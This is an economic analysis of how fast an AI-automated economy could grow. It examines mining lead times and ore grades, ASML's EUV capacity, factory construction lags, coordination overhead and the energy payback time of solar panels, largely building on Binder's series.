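Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much capital per tonne over the first several doublings, and mines for iron and other ores about 1.5 times as much. In the growth model based on input-output tables, this lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. At emergency plant use, it adds about a week to the 10.5-month doubling time. Adding up Binder's results for the separate groups of metals gives a smaller reduction in the growth rate, roughly 0.01 a year.

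The effect is small because metal mines are a tiny part of the capital that has to double. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed twenty times as much capital, growth would fall only from 0.788 to 0.751 a year. That implies that these mines make up about 0.25 percent of the capital in Binder's model economy, so a twentyfold increase adds only about 5 percent to the total. Binder puts mining as a whole at about 1 percent of American output.

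Most of the metal in a fast-growing economy is iron, which is abundant. The richest iron ore contains only about twice as much iron as the poorest, so ore grades can't fall very far. For other metals, poorer ore affects only the steps before smelting. Copper mines, for example, send smelters a concentrate of about 30 percent copper whatever the ore's grade, so smelters need no extra equipment.

Oil and gas matter much more than metals. In Binder's main estimate, higher mining and energy costs lower growth at emergency use by 0.09 a year, and about two-thirds of that comes from oil and gas.

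The smooth estimate for copper probably fails before the economy has grown tenfold. In ore with more than about 0.1 percent copper, the metal forms separate mineral grains, which a mill can free by grinding the rock. In ordinary rock the copper atoms sit inside the crystals of other minerals, and a company would have to break down the whole rock chemically to get them out. Binder, following a 1976 argument by Skinner, estimates that this would take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

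By Binder's rule, an economy ten times as large would need 8 billion tonnes of copper in all, of which 7.2 billion are still in the ground. Estimates of the world's copper resources, including undiscovered deposits, are only 5 to 6 billion tonnes. Ordinary ore would therefore last for about three doublings. If the capital needed for mining then rose a hundredfold, the economy's doubling time would increase from 10.5 months to about 13, judging by the small share of capital in these mines. A thousandfold rise would push it above three years.

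Long before that, manufacturers would switch to aluminium wherever they could. An aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines are already aluminium. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large, which hardly matters in a substation but could be awkward in a robot's joints. Aluminium ore is plentiful, and the main requirement is electricity, about 15 megawatt-hours to smelt each tonne. Replacing a tonne of copper takes half a tonne of aluminium, so manufacturers could get around a shortage of copper ore by using about 7.5 megawatt-hours of electricity for each tonne of copper they replace.

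### Mines that take years to open

The commenter who argued with Davidson worried more about how long mining takes than about what it costs. By the commenter's figures, exploring a deposit and showing that it is worth mining takes over a decade, planning and permits take another 1.8 years, and construction takes 2.6 years. Unlike most factories, a mine has to be built where the ore is. In *Geopolitics of Materials*, Digital Watch's summary of a panel discussion, Jonathan Price similarly says that a mine takes 10 to 20 years to go from conception to production, compared with 1 to 3 years for a data centre. Price also expects copper demand to double by 2035 and supply to fall 30 percent short of it.

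Davidson replied that even if a mine always took three years to build, robots could still double every year. Each year, companies would start enough mines to supply the economy they expected three years later, which would be eight times as large, so the number of mines would also double every year. Davidson thought robot owners could afford this because mines cost much less than the rest of industry's capital.

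The reply is correct for an economy that is already growing steadily, but starting mines early is expensive. Steel that goes into an unfinished mine can't go into a factory that would already be producing more steel. If all the materials for a mine had to be on site on the first day, the mine would take up eight times as large a share of the economy's output as one that opened at once. If companies spread the work evenly over the three years, the factor is

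(e^(rL) − 1)/(rL) = (8 − 1)/2.08, or about 3.4,

where r is the growth rate of 0.69 a year and L is the construction time of three years.

Together with the effect of poorer ore, this would multiply the capital needed for copper, nickel, lead and zinc by about 9, and for iron and other ores by between 5 and 6. Based on interpolation between Binder's results, the combined increase would cut growth at emergency use from 0.79 to about 0.73 a year and lengthen the doubling time from 10.5 months to a little over 11. Taking three years to build mines slows growth so little mainly because mines are such a small part of the economy. The same delay for power stations or steelworks would slow it far more.

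The commenter also asked how anyone would finance new mines if an AI boom drove up interest rates. High interest rates are the same cost in another form, so we should not count them as a further obstacle. Investors who could double their money every year by building robots would expect a mine that opened in three years to repay eight times their investment.

Exploration and permits take longer than construction, but they tie up very little steel. The difficulty is planning so far ahead. Ten years before a mine opened, an economy that doubled every year would be a thousandth of the size it reached by the opening, and nobody would be looking for deposits on the scale it would later need. At first, though, companies could use deposits they already know about. Copper reserves, the known ore that companies can mine profitably now, contain 980 million tonnes, enough for the first doubling. All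 identified deposits contain about 2.1 billion tonnes, enough for nearly two doublings. Davidson asked how much of the usual delay is bureaucratic, and how much faster companies could build if they worked day and night and spent ten times as much. We can't tell from the commenter's figures, because they describe mines that companies opened with less urgency.

Davidson's reply is weakest at the start of a boom, when nobody has yet begun the extra mines. American mines already run at about 85 percent of capacity, so they could produce less than a fifth more. Yet Binder's fastest-growing economy devotes eleven times as large a share of its output to primary metals as today's economy does. *The AI Industrial Explosion* simulates a transition in which metal production doubles within months, but only because new capacity starts working as soon as somebody pays for it. If new mines take three years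 to open, robot makers would at first have to outbid carmakers and builders for metal, and a large robot industry would have to wait for the new mines.

### How fast chip production can grow

Chips are a harder case than metal because only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* puts ASML's capacity at about 65 of these machines a year, with a wait of 12 to 18 months for delivery. It argues that even if AI did all the engineering, ASML would still depend on specialised suppliers with their own limits. However, it assumes there are no humanoid robots, and some of those limits might disappear once robots could work in the suppliers' factories.

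Theo Saville's *Counting Atoms* (2026) makes the stronger claim that doubling ASML's output from 48 EUV machines a year would take 5 to 7 years. Each machine contains mirrors that the German firm Zeiss must polish flat to within atoms, which is very hard to speed up.

ASML's plans are faster than that. In July 2026 the company said it would raise output of its most important machines by roughly 30 percent in each of the next two years without building new cleanrooms, according to *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026). At that rate, output doubles in 2.6 years. Two such increases would raise output from 65 machines a year to 110. Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates* reports that JPMorgan's analysts say ASML is looking for ways to make more than 110 in 2028.

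In October, ASML's chief executive said that planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 would fall short of demand, and that the company was looking for ways to exceed the 30 percent increase planned for 2028 (Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026). So 30 percent a year seems to be roughly what a well-funded company can manage at short notice when people run it and its suppliers. To double every year, ASML would have to grow more than three times as fast.

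Chip plants themselves are less of a problem. In October 2026 TSMC announced another plant for advanced chips in Taiwan, which should start mass production in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. Many ordinary factories take at least as long to build. TSMC has nearly 25 building projects under way and plans to spend $60 to $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on its earnings call.

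Sales figures overstate the growth of chip production. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's revenue in dollars is on course to rise 44 percent in 2026, and at that rate it would double in under two years. But TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* finds that the chip market as a whole is growing by only 11 percent in constant dollars, because most of the growth in sales comes from higher prices. At 11 percent, doubling takes between six and seven years. Neither figure measures the new chips' computing power, which also rises as designs improve.

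#### Whether a small share can hold back the rest

Readers of Binder's series objected that chips might be the main obstacle to doubling industry every year. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips are only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost. Binder added that long lead times would not matter much, because the economy could build a larger chip industry to make up for them. Binder also admitted not having looked at chips in detail, and said the tables might not show a bottleneck inside a broader industry.

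The reply about lead times is the same as Davidson's reply about mines and works for the same reason. The reply about cost is weaker. If chips cost little, the economy can afford many more of them, but ASML and Zeiss may still be unable to make the chipmaking machines in time. If every new robot needed a fixed amount of computing and chip output doubled only every 2.6 years, the number of robots would eventually take that long to double too. The same kind of limit applies to a self-copying factory that has to import some of its parts.

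How soon this happened would depend on how much computing a robot needs. Binder's simulated economy passes 20 million robots around its fourth year. If each robot replaces four workers and one server can handle the computing needed to replace 130 workers, the robots need about 615,000 servers, which would cost $170 billion at $275,000 each. Creative Strategies' *The Semiconductor Gigacycle* forecasts that the world will buy $800 to $850 billion worth of AI servers in 2030, so 20 million robots would need about a fifth of one year's supply. If the number of robots kept doubling every year, their owners would be buying most of that supply within three years. One of the objectors had similarly suggested that chips might hold back the fourth doubling rather than the first.

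If each robot needed a hundred times as much computing, which is within the plausible range given in Binder's source, the first 20 million robots would need about twenty years' supply of chips. Chips would then limit the number of robots almost from the beginning.

Another commenter suggested that only production of the most advanced chips would be hard to expand, and that production of older types could grow quickly. Robots need many older chips to control motors and read sensors, and the industry that makes them is already huge. Creative Strategies estimates that in 2024 AI chips took up less than 0.2 percent of the silicon wafers used to make chips, though they brought in about 20 percent of chip revenue. But chipmakers also need lithography machines for many older chips, and the commenter gave no figures for how quickly production of these chips could grow.

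More efficient AI would help more than older chips would. If algorithms kept getting three times as efficient each year, as Todd expects, 30 percent more AI chips would be enough to run nearly four times as many robots, and the supply of advanced chips could keep up with yearly doublings. But better algorithms would not reduce the number of ordinary chips in each robot's body, so factories would have to double their output of those chips as often as the robots doubled.

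## Construction time, transport and coordination

Even with enough metal and chips, a robot maker that wanted to double its output would have to wait for a new factory. A payback time leaves out this wait, along with the time needed to tune new machines, move parts between plants and coordinate the growth of thousands of suppliers.

### How long factories take to build

Binder's example of fast construction is Tesla's Gigafactory Shanghai, finished in 168 days. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019) reports that these were working days, counted from the permits to the electricity connection. The article equates them with about six months, but at five working days a week they come to nearly eight. The Chinese government helped by approving the project unusually quickly. Tesla announced trial production in October 2019. Elon Musk expected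 the plant to make at least 1,000 cars a week by the end of that year, a small fraction of its current output, though Tesla has since enlarged it.

Tesla built a second Shanghai plant, the Megafactory, at the same speed, according to *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles*, a page from Lin-gang Special Area, the district where both plants stand. Denain and Rivière say Chinese factories usually take 10 to 12 months. In the West it can be quicker to convert an old plant, as Ford did in Louisville. Denain and Rivière consider the building less important than the production line inside it, because engineers have to install and test precision equipment, develop the process and train workers.

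Broader surveys give longer times. The US Census Bureau's *Average Number of Months from Start to Completion for Private Nonresidential Construction* covers buildings finished in 2021 and 2022. *The Facts About Time* (Brooks, 2000) uses lead times for listed companies' new plants, taken from newspapers and trade journals. *K Wasn’t Built in a Day* (Fernandes and Rigato, 2025) uses records of 42,691 completed projects in India, including factories, canals and airports.

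| Project | Period measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Shanghai Megafactory | Start of construction to first product | 9 months |
| Ford's Louisville plant | Conversion to electric vehicles | 8 to 10 months |
| American manufacturing buildings | Start to completion | 10.7 months on average |
| The same, costing $10 million or more | Start to completion | 17.9 months on average |
| New plants of listed companies | Construction lead time | About 2 years in most industries |
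| Indian projects | Announcement to completion | 2.5 years (median) |

The Indian figure is long partly because it includes planning. Counting unfinished projects, the average project spent 19 months in planning and 26 under construction. A project that cost ten times as much took about one and a half times as long. Brooks, however, found that size generally made no difference. So building many small factories instead of a few large ones would speed up construction only a little.

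### From construction time to lag

How much a slow project holds back growth depends on its lag, which is about half the construction time if the builder spends money evenly. The lag is slightly longer than half when growth is fast, because the resources spent earliest could have grown the most elsewhere. In an economy that doubled every year, a two-year project would have a lag of 13.4 months instead of 12.

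The lag also depends on the order of the work. If machines make up half the cost of a one-year project and arrive on the last day, the lag falls from six months to three. Commissioning, when engineers test and tune the finished plant, lengthens the lag. The company has paid for nearly everything by then, so each month of commissioning adds a full month to the lag, compared with about half a month for each month of construction. A plant that takes a year to build and six months to commission therefore has about the same lag as one that takes two years to build and works immediately.

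In the first part of the series, Binder used separate lags for buildings and equipment. Each makes up about half of the capital in the model economy, so a one-month lag for all equipment slows growth about as much as a one-month lag for all buildings. With a lag of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, the doubling time at emergency plant use rises from about 12 months to 14. The simple lag formula gives the same result for a single lag of 3.5 months, the average of the two.

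In the third part, Binder gave each industry its own lags and added delays for commissioning, production and transport. The growth rate came to 0.68 a year, a doubling time of just over 12 months. Without any lags it would be 10.5 months. The cruder method of the first part gives 0.63 under similar conditions, so the extra detail hardly changes the estimate. (These figures leave out the rising cost of mining and energy.)

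The 0.68 figure corresponds to a single lag of about 2.6 months, which is short compared with the construction times above. Binder assumes that advanced AI removes all permit and paperwork delays, and that every project is built as quickly as the fastest so far. If the average lag were a year instead, the doubling time would rise to about 17 months. Slow construction could therefore add several months to each doubling, but it would not by itself slow growth to near today's pace.

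### What robots could speed up

Much of the time a project takes comes from choices about labour and money. Builders rarely pay for a second or third shift, so work usually stops at night. Fernandes and Rigato mention the Pentagon, where crews worked around the clock during the Second World War to finish early. It cost 80 percent more than planned, $63 million instead of $35 million.

Whether such a premium is worth paying depends on how fast the rest of the economy is growing. Suppose a company can complete a project in either one year or two, spending its money evenly over that time. In an economy that doubles every year, it could justify paying up to 50 percent more for the one-year project, because its resources would be idle for less time. At an interest rate of 5 percent, it could justify paying only 2 or 3 percent more. Builders today therefore have little reason to find out how fast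 they could work. The Pentagon's 80 percent premium would be too high even in the fast-growing economy if it only cut the time from two years to one, but robots that cost no more to run at night than during the day should make faster construction cheaper.

Fernandes and Rigato also have statistical evidence that companies can change how long projects take. After Indian regulators made banks set aside more money for bad loans, companies that relied on the affected banks found it harder to borrow, which made early income more valuable to them. A typical increase in a company's exposure to this tighter credit raised its chance of completing a project in any given period by 6 percent and cut new starts by 7.5 percent. Projects close to completion sped up the most. The effect is small, but the change in incentives was also small compared with an economy in which money could double in a year.

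Other delays come from chemistry and heat, and extra workers can do little to shorten them. Binder allows two weeks for precast concrete parts to cure. Builders can cast these parts while others prepare the site, so the rest of the factory does not have to wait. New furnace linings also need time to cure, and operators have to condition a chemical plant's catalysts before it can run normally.

A further problem for new chip plants is that many of their first chips are faulty. A wafer takes about 90 days to pass through an advanced plant, so engineers who change an early step may wait three months to see the result in a finished chip. AI could choose better experiments and run many at once, but it would still have to wait for the wafers. Binder assumes that AI makes production cycles three times as fast in nearly every industry. This is plausible for chips only if wafers now spend most of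 those 90 days waiting between machines.

### Coordination overhead

A factory that opens on time still depends on its suppliers. Coordination overhead is the time, work and idle equipment needed to keep many specialised producers synchronised. It includes delays between the links of a supply chain, effort spent on planning and inspection, and mismatches where one sector outgrows another that it depends on.

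#### Time between links

Transport and storage add little to costs when the economy doubles every year, but a great deal when it doubles every few weeks. If a machine passes through five plants that each add a fifth of its value, and each stage takes three weeks including transport, the first plant's contribution is tied up for 15 weeks and the last plant's for 3, an average of 9. In an economy that doubles every year, this delay adds about 13 percent to the machine's real cost. If every plant also keeps two weeks' stock in case of late deliveries, the average delay is 15 weeks and the added cost is 22 percent. If the economy doubled every six weeks, the same delays would multiply the cost by 2.8 and 5.7.

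Binder's third part includes most of this time. It estimates shipping times from an American freight survey, and allows one to three weeks for production in most industries, three days for steel and a week for aluminium and cement. But it assumes that factories use parts almost as soon as they arrive, so there is little stock to protect against late deliveries. That is optimistic for an economy in which most suppliers would be new.

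#### Planning and inspection

The input-output tables include what companies now spend on managers, accountants and consultants, so Binder's estimates allow for planning at roughly today's level. The third part removes the spending that exists only to manage human workers, though Binder calls the share removed a crude estimate. The model doesn't include any extra planning that yearly doublings would require, such as checking thousands of new suppliers and inspecting their first products. AI could do the paperwork cheaply, but trial runs and tests would cost more because they occupy machines that could otherwise be producing.

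#### Mismatch

Robot joints show how mismatch can arise. Each joint needs a reducer, a precise set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak motion into slow, strong motion. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes about 3 million of one important type a year, and a humanoid needs six. Even if robot makers bought all of them, they could build only 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times as many as in 2025. If their factories had capacity for two million humanoids a year, three-quarters of it would be idle until more reducers arrived. Reducers don't need clean rooms, so Denain and Rivière think output could rise 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand surged, compared with about four times under current plans.

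According to Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, most makers of large transformers take two to four years to deliver one, and new 100-megawatt connections in Northern Virginia take seven years on average. Binder allows only three months for a transformer, which covers making it but not the wait in the queue. As with mines, this is reasonable once growth is steady, but too optimistic for the first few years of a boom, when the queues would probably get longer.

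Mistakes in planning would also waste more capacity. Suppose a company expects the economy to double every year and builds a plant, due to open in two years, sized for four times today's demand. If the economy actually doubles every 15 months, demand will only have tripled by then, and about a quarter of the plant will be idle. In an economy that takes 20 years to double, the same relative error would leave less than 2 percent of the plant idle. Binder does not model such errors. Each estimate of the fastest growth assumes that every industry expands by exactly the right amount.

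### Starting from today's economy

The largest mismatch would come at the beginning, because today's economy produces many consumer goods and services but few machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (Binder, 2026) estimates how long it would take to correct this mismatch.

Binder starts with a simple model in which investors spend a fixed share f of the economy's output Y on a separate, fully automated sector. The sector's capital K starts at zero and grows at the Von Neumann growth rate r, while new investment keeps arriving, so

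dK/dt = rK + fY.

If Y stays constant, the solution is K = (fY/r)(e^(rt) − 1). The automated sector matches the whole existing economy when K reaches kY, where k is the capital needed for one dollar of yearly output. This happens after

t = (1/r) × ln(1 + rk/f).

About 13 percent of American output now goes into buildings, equipment and housing. If investors put that much into the automated sector, total output would double in about five years, compared with about twelve if they invested only 0.1 percent. The difference is small because the automated sector soon grows mostly by reinvesting its own output. So even a small group of investors could start the process, although total output would take several years longer to double.

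In the main model in Part 2, an imaginary planner decides how much each of 71 industries should produce and invest, while people keep consuming as much as they do today. Machinery and metal production double within months because they begin far below what a fast-growing economy needs. Electricity and other utilities grow more slowly because they are already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder uses the output of utilities as a measure of the economy's size, since everything else needs energy.

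With plants running at emergency levels and no lags, utilities take 2.4 years to double, another 1.4 years to double again and 1.1 years to double a third time. With realistic lags, the first doubling takes about four years. The table shows how long utilities take to reach two and four times their present output, depending on the lag and on how much of its output the economy reinvests:

| Share reinvested | Output | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
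|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | Twice today's | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 50 percent | Four times today's | 4.5 years | 6.6 years | 8.4 years |
| 30 percent | Twice today's | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 30 percent | Four times today's | 6.6 years | 8.5 years | More than 10 years |

Reinvesting more than about 70 percent would not help in the early years, because the economy would not yet have enough factories making machinery and other capital goods to use the extra savings. Scrapping old buildings and machines for parts would save a few months at most. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but people are still using most of it, and much of it is housing, which is of little use for building factories.

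The transition could be slower than this, because no real planner would know in advance exactly what each industry needed. The model also assumes that automation works well from the first day, while real builders would still be learning how to use robots. And it treats each industry as a whole, so it cannot show a shortage of transformers or reducers. But Binder expects companies to have built many more machines and power stations by the time AI could automate everything, which would give the economy a head start.

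Wartime production suggests that building an industry from almost nothing takes about a few years. According to Denain and Rivière, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry during the Second World War, even with huge government spending. Production of simple goods can grow faster. Small workshops started making cheap attack drones after Russia invaded Ukraine, and output passed two million a year although there were no conventional factories at first. Power stations and steelworks are much more like rubber plants than drone workshops.

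### Whether AI would remove the delays

In Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra of the AI research organisation METR and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debate when AI systems could keep running and multiplying if every human died. This requires full closure, including robots that run the mines, power stations and chip plants. Cotra thinks AI systems will more likely than not reach this point within ten years. Lee gives them less than a 10 percent chance of reaching it within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

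Lee expects physical businesses to grow slowly even when their technology works. He visited Starship, a company whose robots deliver lunches along pavements, and thought the robots would soon be everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were still uncommon. He suspects they needed too many repairs and too much human help for such a low-margin business. Starship's low margins make it a weak comparison for robots that could repay their cost in months, but repairs would matter for those robots too. If a motor in a robot's elbow wore out every week, its owner would need many spare parts and somebody to fit them.

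Lee also doubts that AI would have all the knowledge it needs. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, other people might take decades to restart the plants. Much of what the workers know is unwritten, such as which settings prevent a fault in a particular machine. Cotra replies that companies would train AI on this work beforehand because it would be profitable, and that capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Her reply is convincing for plants that are still running, where AI could learn alongside the experts. Trial and error would be slower in a new plant, especially if each attempt took weeks.

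Lee's strongest point is that the last 1 percent of tasks are spread over a huge number of places. If a mine in Chile needs a person for one job, that person has to be in Chile. This weakens Binder's argument that people displaced by robots could do whatever the robots can't, because one person can't attend to many distant sites. Keeping one person on duty at a site around the clock takes about four full-time workers. A million sites would need 4.2 million workers, and after five doublings the sites would need over 130 million. Companies could reduce the number of workers needed by building larger sites, or by designing equipment so that robots could do the remaining jobs. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over most of these jobs, because she thinks robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies.

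Binder accepts that companies might adopt AI slowly, but argues that this would only delay rapid growth. Nobody knows whether AI able to do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few more years matter little by comparison. Binder also expects AI workers to spread faster than cars or trains did, because hiring them would be more like hiring skilled people than adopting a new machine. Generative AI has already spread faster than personal computers or the internet.

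This is a good argument about delays that happen only once. If companies take five years to trust robots and then use them everywhere, growth starts five years later and is just as fast. But some delays would recur with every new factory and lengthen every doubling. How much they lengthen it depends on when they occur. As with mines, a year's wait for a permit before construction ties up few resources, but a year's wait for a safety inspection or a grid connection after construction would leave the whole plant idle. Adding a year's wait after construction to the lags in Binder's third part would raise the doubling time from 12 months to about 18.

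Governments could also ban automated factories. Binder thinks a ban would be hard to maintain because the factories could move to another state or country, which would then grow much richer. In Moorhouse's interview, he also argues that competition would make it hard for countries to keep growth low. Such competition is a strong reason to doubt that every country would hold back for decades, but a weaker reason to expect quick approval of each plant, since a government that welcomes robot factories can still delay each one with inspections.

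## Energy payback time as a limit on growth

Factories need power, and building the solar farm or power station that supplies it takes energy. Energy payback time is how long an energy source takes to deliver as much energy as went into making it. For example, a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make from raw materials and yields 10 MJ a day has an energy payback time of ten days.

Suppose an economy gets all its energy from such panels and uses all of it to make more. A thousand panels generate 10,000 MJ a day, enough to make 100 new ones, so the stock grows by a tenth each day and doubles in 0.693 × 10 days, or about a week. It couldn't grow faster even if labour, machines and materials were free. In general, if E is the energy payback time, the growth rate r can't exceed 1/E. Today's panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, so an economy that ran on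 them alone would need at least 8.3 months to double.

Existing power stations could make the number of panels grow faster for a while, but they would not make the total energy supply double any sooner. Suppose panels with a one-year payback supply a tenth of an economy's energy, fuel-burning stations supply the rest, and all of it goes into making panels. The number of panels then doubles in about five weeks, but the total supply grows by only a tenth in that time and takes 8.3 months to double.

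### Primary energy and delivered electricity

Published payback times usually count primary energy, which is the energy in a fuel before a power station turns it into electricity. For instance, *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV systems* (Stucki, Götz and colleagues, 2024) converts both the energy spent on a solar system and the electricity it generates into non-renewable primary energy. A power station burns roughly three units of fuel energy to produce one unit of electricity, so this method counts each unit of electricity from a panel as about three units of primary energy.

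An economy that runs only on solar panels has no fuel to save, so the relevant payback time compares the electricity needed to make the panels with the electricity they deliver. The two methods give different answers only if panel makers also burn fuel. If they use only electricity, converting to primary energy multiplies the input and the output by the same factor. Suppose a panel takes one megawatt-hour of electricity and one of heat from gas to make, and yields one megawatt-hour of electricity a year. If each unit of electricity counts as three of primary energy, the panel takes four megawatt-hours to make and yields three a year, so its payback time is 16 months. If its makers had to use solar electricity for the heat as well, the payback time would be two years.

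Converting a panel's electrical output to primary energy can greatly shorten its calculated payback time. *Circularity in Perovskite-Based Tandem Photovoltaics for Terawatt-Scale Deployment* (2026) reviews panels that combine silicon with perovskites, a family of crystals that absorb light well in very thin layers. A laboratory version takes 13,840 MJ of primary energy to make per kilowatt of capacity and would yield about 4,900 MJ of electricity a year in a sunny place. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 2.8 years, but the review reports 1.3 years because it also converts the output to primary energy. The right figure for a solar economy is somewhere between the two, depending on how much of the primary energy used to make the panel went into generating electricity.

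### How long today's panels take

*Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) puts the energy payback time of new solar systems at about one year, depending on location. It has fallen partly because manufacturers now use much less silicon per watt. For a European roof, Stucki and colleagues calculate 1.0 year for ordinary silicon panels and 0.8 years for panels that use a thin film of cadmium telluride.

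*Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (Beck, 2026) compares the primary energy spent on a system with the electricity it delivers, without converting that electricity to primary energy. For Central Europe, its figures imply payback times of about 1.5 years for rooftop systems and 1.7 to 2 years for large solar farms.

Energy payback time depends heavily on location. pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) reports that the same Chinese-made panel would have a payback time of 0.44 years in India and 1.42 years in Canada. India doesn't get three times as much sunshine as Canada, so part of the gap probably comes from how the panel's output is converted to primary energy. The same output counts as more primary energy where it replaces electricity from inefficient coal plants than where it replaces hydropower. In an economy powered entirely by the sun, a location could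 shorten the payback time only by being sunnier.

Most of the energy used to make a solar power system goes into things other than the silicon cells. Based on Stucki and colleagues' figures for each manufacturing step, turning quartz into a finished silicon panel takes about 300 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt of capacity. A rooftop system in Europe generates that much in under four months. Most of the remaining energy goes into materials such as glass and aluminium, and into the mounting, wiring and inverter. Better silicon processing alone would therefore shorten the payback time by only a few months.

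Ordinary progress is also slow by the standards of this debate. According to Stucki and colleagues, the non-renewable energy needed per unit of electricity from ordinary silicon panels fell by 13 percent between their 2021 and 2023 updates. At that pace it would halve in about ten years. pv magazine's *IEA PVPS updates benchmark PV life cycle inventory with 83 factory assessments* (2026) reports major gains in silicon recycling and wafer efficiency since 2020. But manufacturers have been trying to make cheap panels that last for decades, and have had little reason to minimise energy payback time.

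#### Storage and backup

The usual payback figures leave out batteries, backup power and most of the grid. Beck estimates their effect on the energy return of a mix of 80 percent wind and 20 percent solar power in Central Europe. The energy return is the electricity a system delivers over its lifetime divided by the primary energy needed to build, run and maintain it.

| Storage | Energy return |
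|---|---|
| None | 10.7 to 16.0 |
| One hour of batteries | 7.1 to 12.5 |
| 24 hours of batteries | 0.7 to 2.3 |
| Hydrogen for seasonal shortages | 3.4 to 7.7 |

A system with an energy return below 1 never repays the energy invested in it. By these estimates, adding enough batteries for a whole day could raise the energy investment sevenfold or more.

The returns exaggerate how much storage would slow a growing economy, because they include all the replacement batteries a system needs over several decades. An economy has to make only the first set to start using a new solar farm. Central Europe is also a hard case because it has long spells of dark, windless winter weather. Robot factories could go to sunnier places or stop work at night, but machines that stand idle for half the day take longer to make their replacements.

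### Solar plants that build solar plants

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a 1995 design by Lackner and Wendt for a solar-powered colony of small robots, or "auxons", that would copy itself in a desert. Some robots would dig up topsoil and carry it to electric ovens, which would extract metals and silicon. Others would turn these into machine parts and solar panels, and assemble them. The colony would double every three to six months. Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself* mentions a colony of a million square kilometres. Starting from one square kilometre, a colony would need 20 doublings to reach that size, which would take 5 to 10 years.

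Lackner and Wendt wanted to build nearly everything from the ten most common elements in desert soil. To obtain a rare element, the robots would have to process far more soil than ended up in the machines, and the extra energy would slow their growth. But Freitas and Merkle note that Lackner and Wendt didn't work out what the robots would be made of, or show that the colony could make all its own materials, so the growth estimate of three to six months is for an incomplete design. The colony's ovens would also run at up to 2,300°C, with a high risk of hydrogen leaks.

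*The 2 Ingredients for Self-Replicating Solar Power* (Welsh, 2010) describes a similar plan that relied on human workers. The Sahara Solar Breeder Project hoped to refine desert sand into silicon for solar panels, which would power more refineries and panel factories. Its leaders said they could meet half the world's energy needs by 2050.

### The objection to doublings in weeks

A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's note raised energy payback as an objection. A solar-powered factory that copies itself has to collect enough energy to make the panels for its copy. The reader concluded that Davidson and Hadshar might be significantly underestimating how long each doubling must take.

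Another reader replied that no law of physics requires solar panels to take a year, rather than a day or two, to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Some plants, such as duckweed, double that quickly on sunlight. This reader accepted the objection for current solar technology, but thought its later relevance would depend on how quickly AI could improve the panels.

The objection does not rule out Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of about a year for the first doublings, because today's solar panels would allow a doubling in 8.3 months if nothing else limited growth. It is much more serious for their later doublings. To double every two weeks, a solar-powered economy would need panels that generated the energy used to make them within 20 days, about 18 times as fast as today's panels do.

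A third reader extended the argument to the machines that use the power. By this reader's rough figures, making a kilogram of industrial equipment takes about 100 MJ, and each kilogram generates or uses 1 to 10 watts. A kilogram of panels would generate 100 MJ in about four months at 10 watts, or about three years at 1 watt. The reader gives a doubling time of several months to a year, which fits only the faster end of that range.

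If the machines that use each watt take as much energy to make as the panels that supply it, the payback time of the whole system is twice that of the panels. With a one-year payback for the panels and continuous reinvestment, the economy would double in about 17 months. This crude estimate happens to match Binder's result from American industrial statistics.

### Why switching to solar power slows growth

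If Binder's automated American economy ran entirely on today's solar panels, its maximum growth rate would fall from 1.15 to 0.48 a year, and its doubling time would rise from about seven months to about 17.

A solar farm takes far more equipment than a gas-fired power station with the same yearly output. The owner of a gas-fired station buys fuel as it is needed, while the owner of a solar farm has to pay for decades of electricity at the start. That is expensive when the same resources could otherwise double within a year. The solar power industry's payback time of 1.6 years would by itself make each doubling take at least 13 months.

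A fast-growing economy could keep burning fossil fuels for its first few doublings, which would speed its growth. But the fuels would eventually run out, and Binder expects enormous carbon dioxide emissions long before then. Nuclear power could supply a much larger economy, but reactors are large and slow to build. Binder considers wind and hydropower too limited in scale. The question is therefore how quickly solar power could repay the energy used to build it if engineers designed it for fast growth.

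### A solar system that lasts one year

In the fourth part of the series on the AI industrial explosion, Binder argues that manufacturers mostly can't make iron and aluminium with much less energy. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for turning ore into metal, and the best plants already use only about twice that. Most of the improvement has to come from using less material.

Today's panels are heavy because they have to survive outdoors for decades. Their front glass is usually 3.2 millimetres thick and weighs about 8 kilograms per square metre. Binder's panel is a plastic film that weighs 100 grams per square metre. Robots would unroll it across the ground and fasten it with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, which absorb different colours of light. The panel only has to last a year, since an economy that doubles every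 few weeks would make nearly all its panels long after the first ones wore out.

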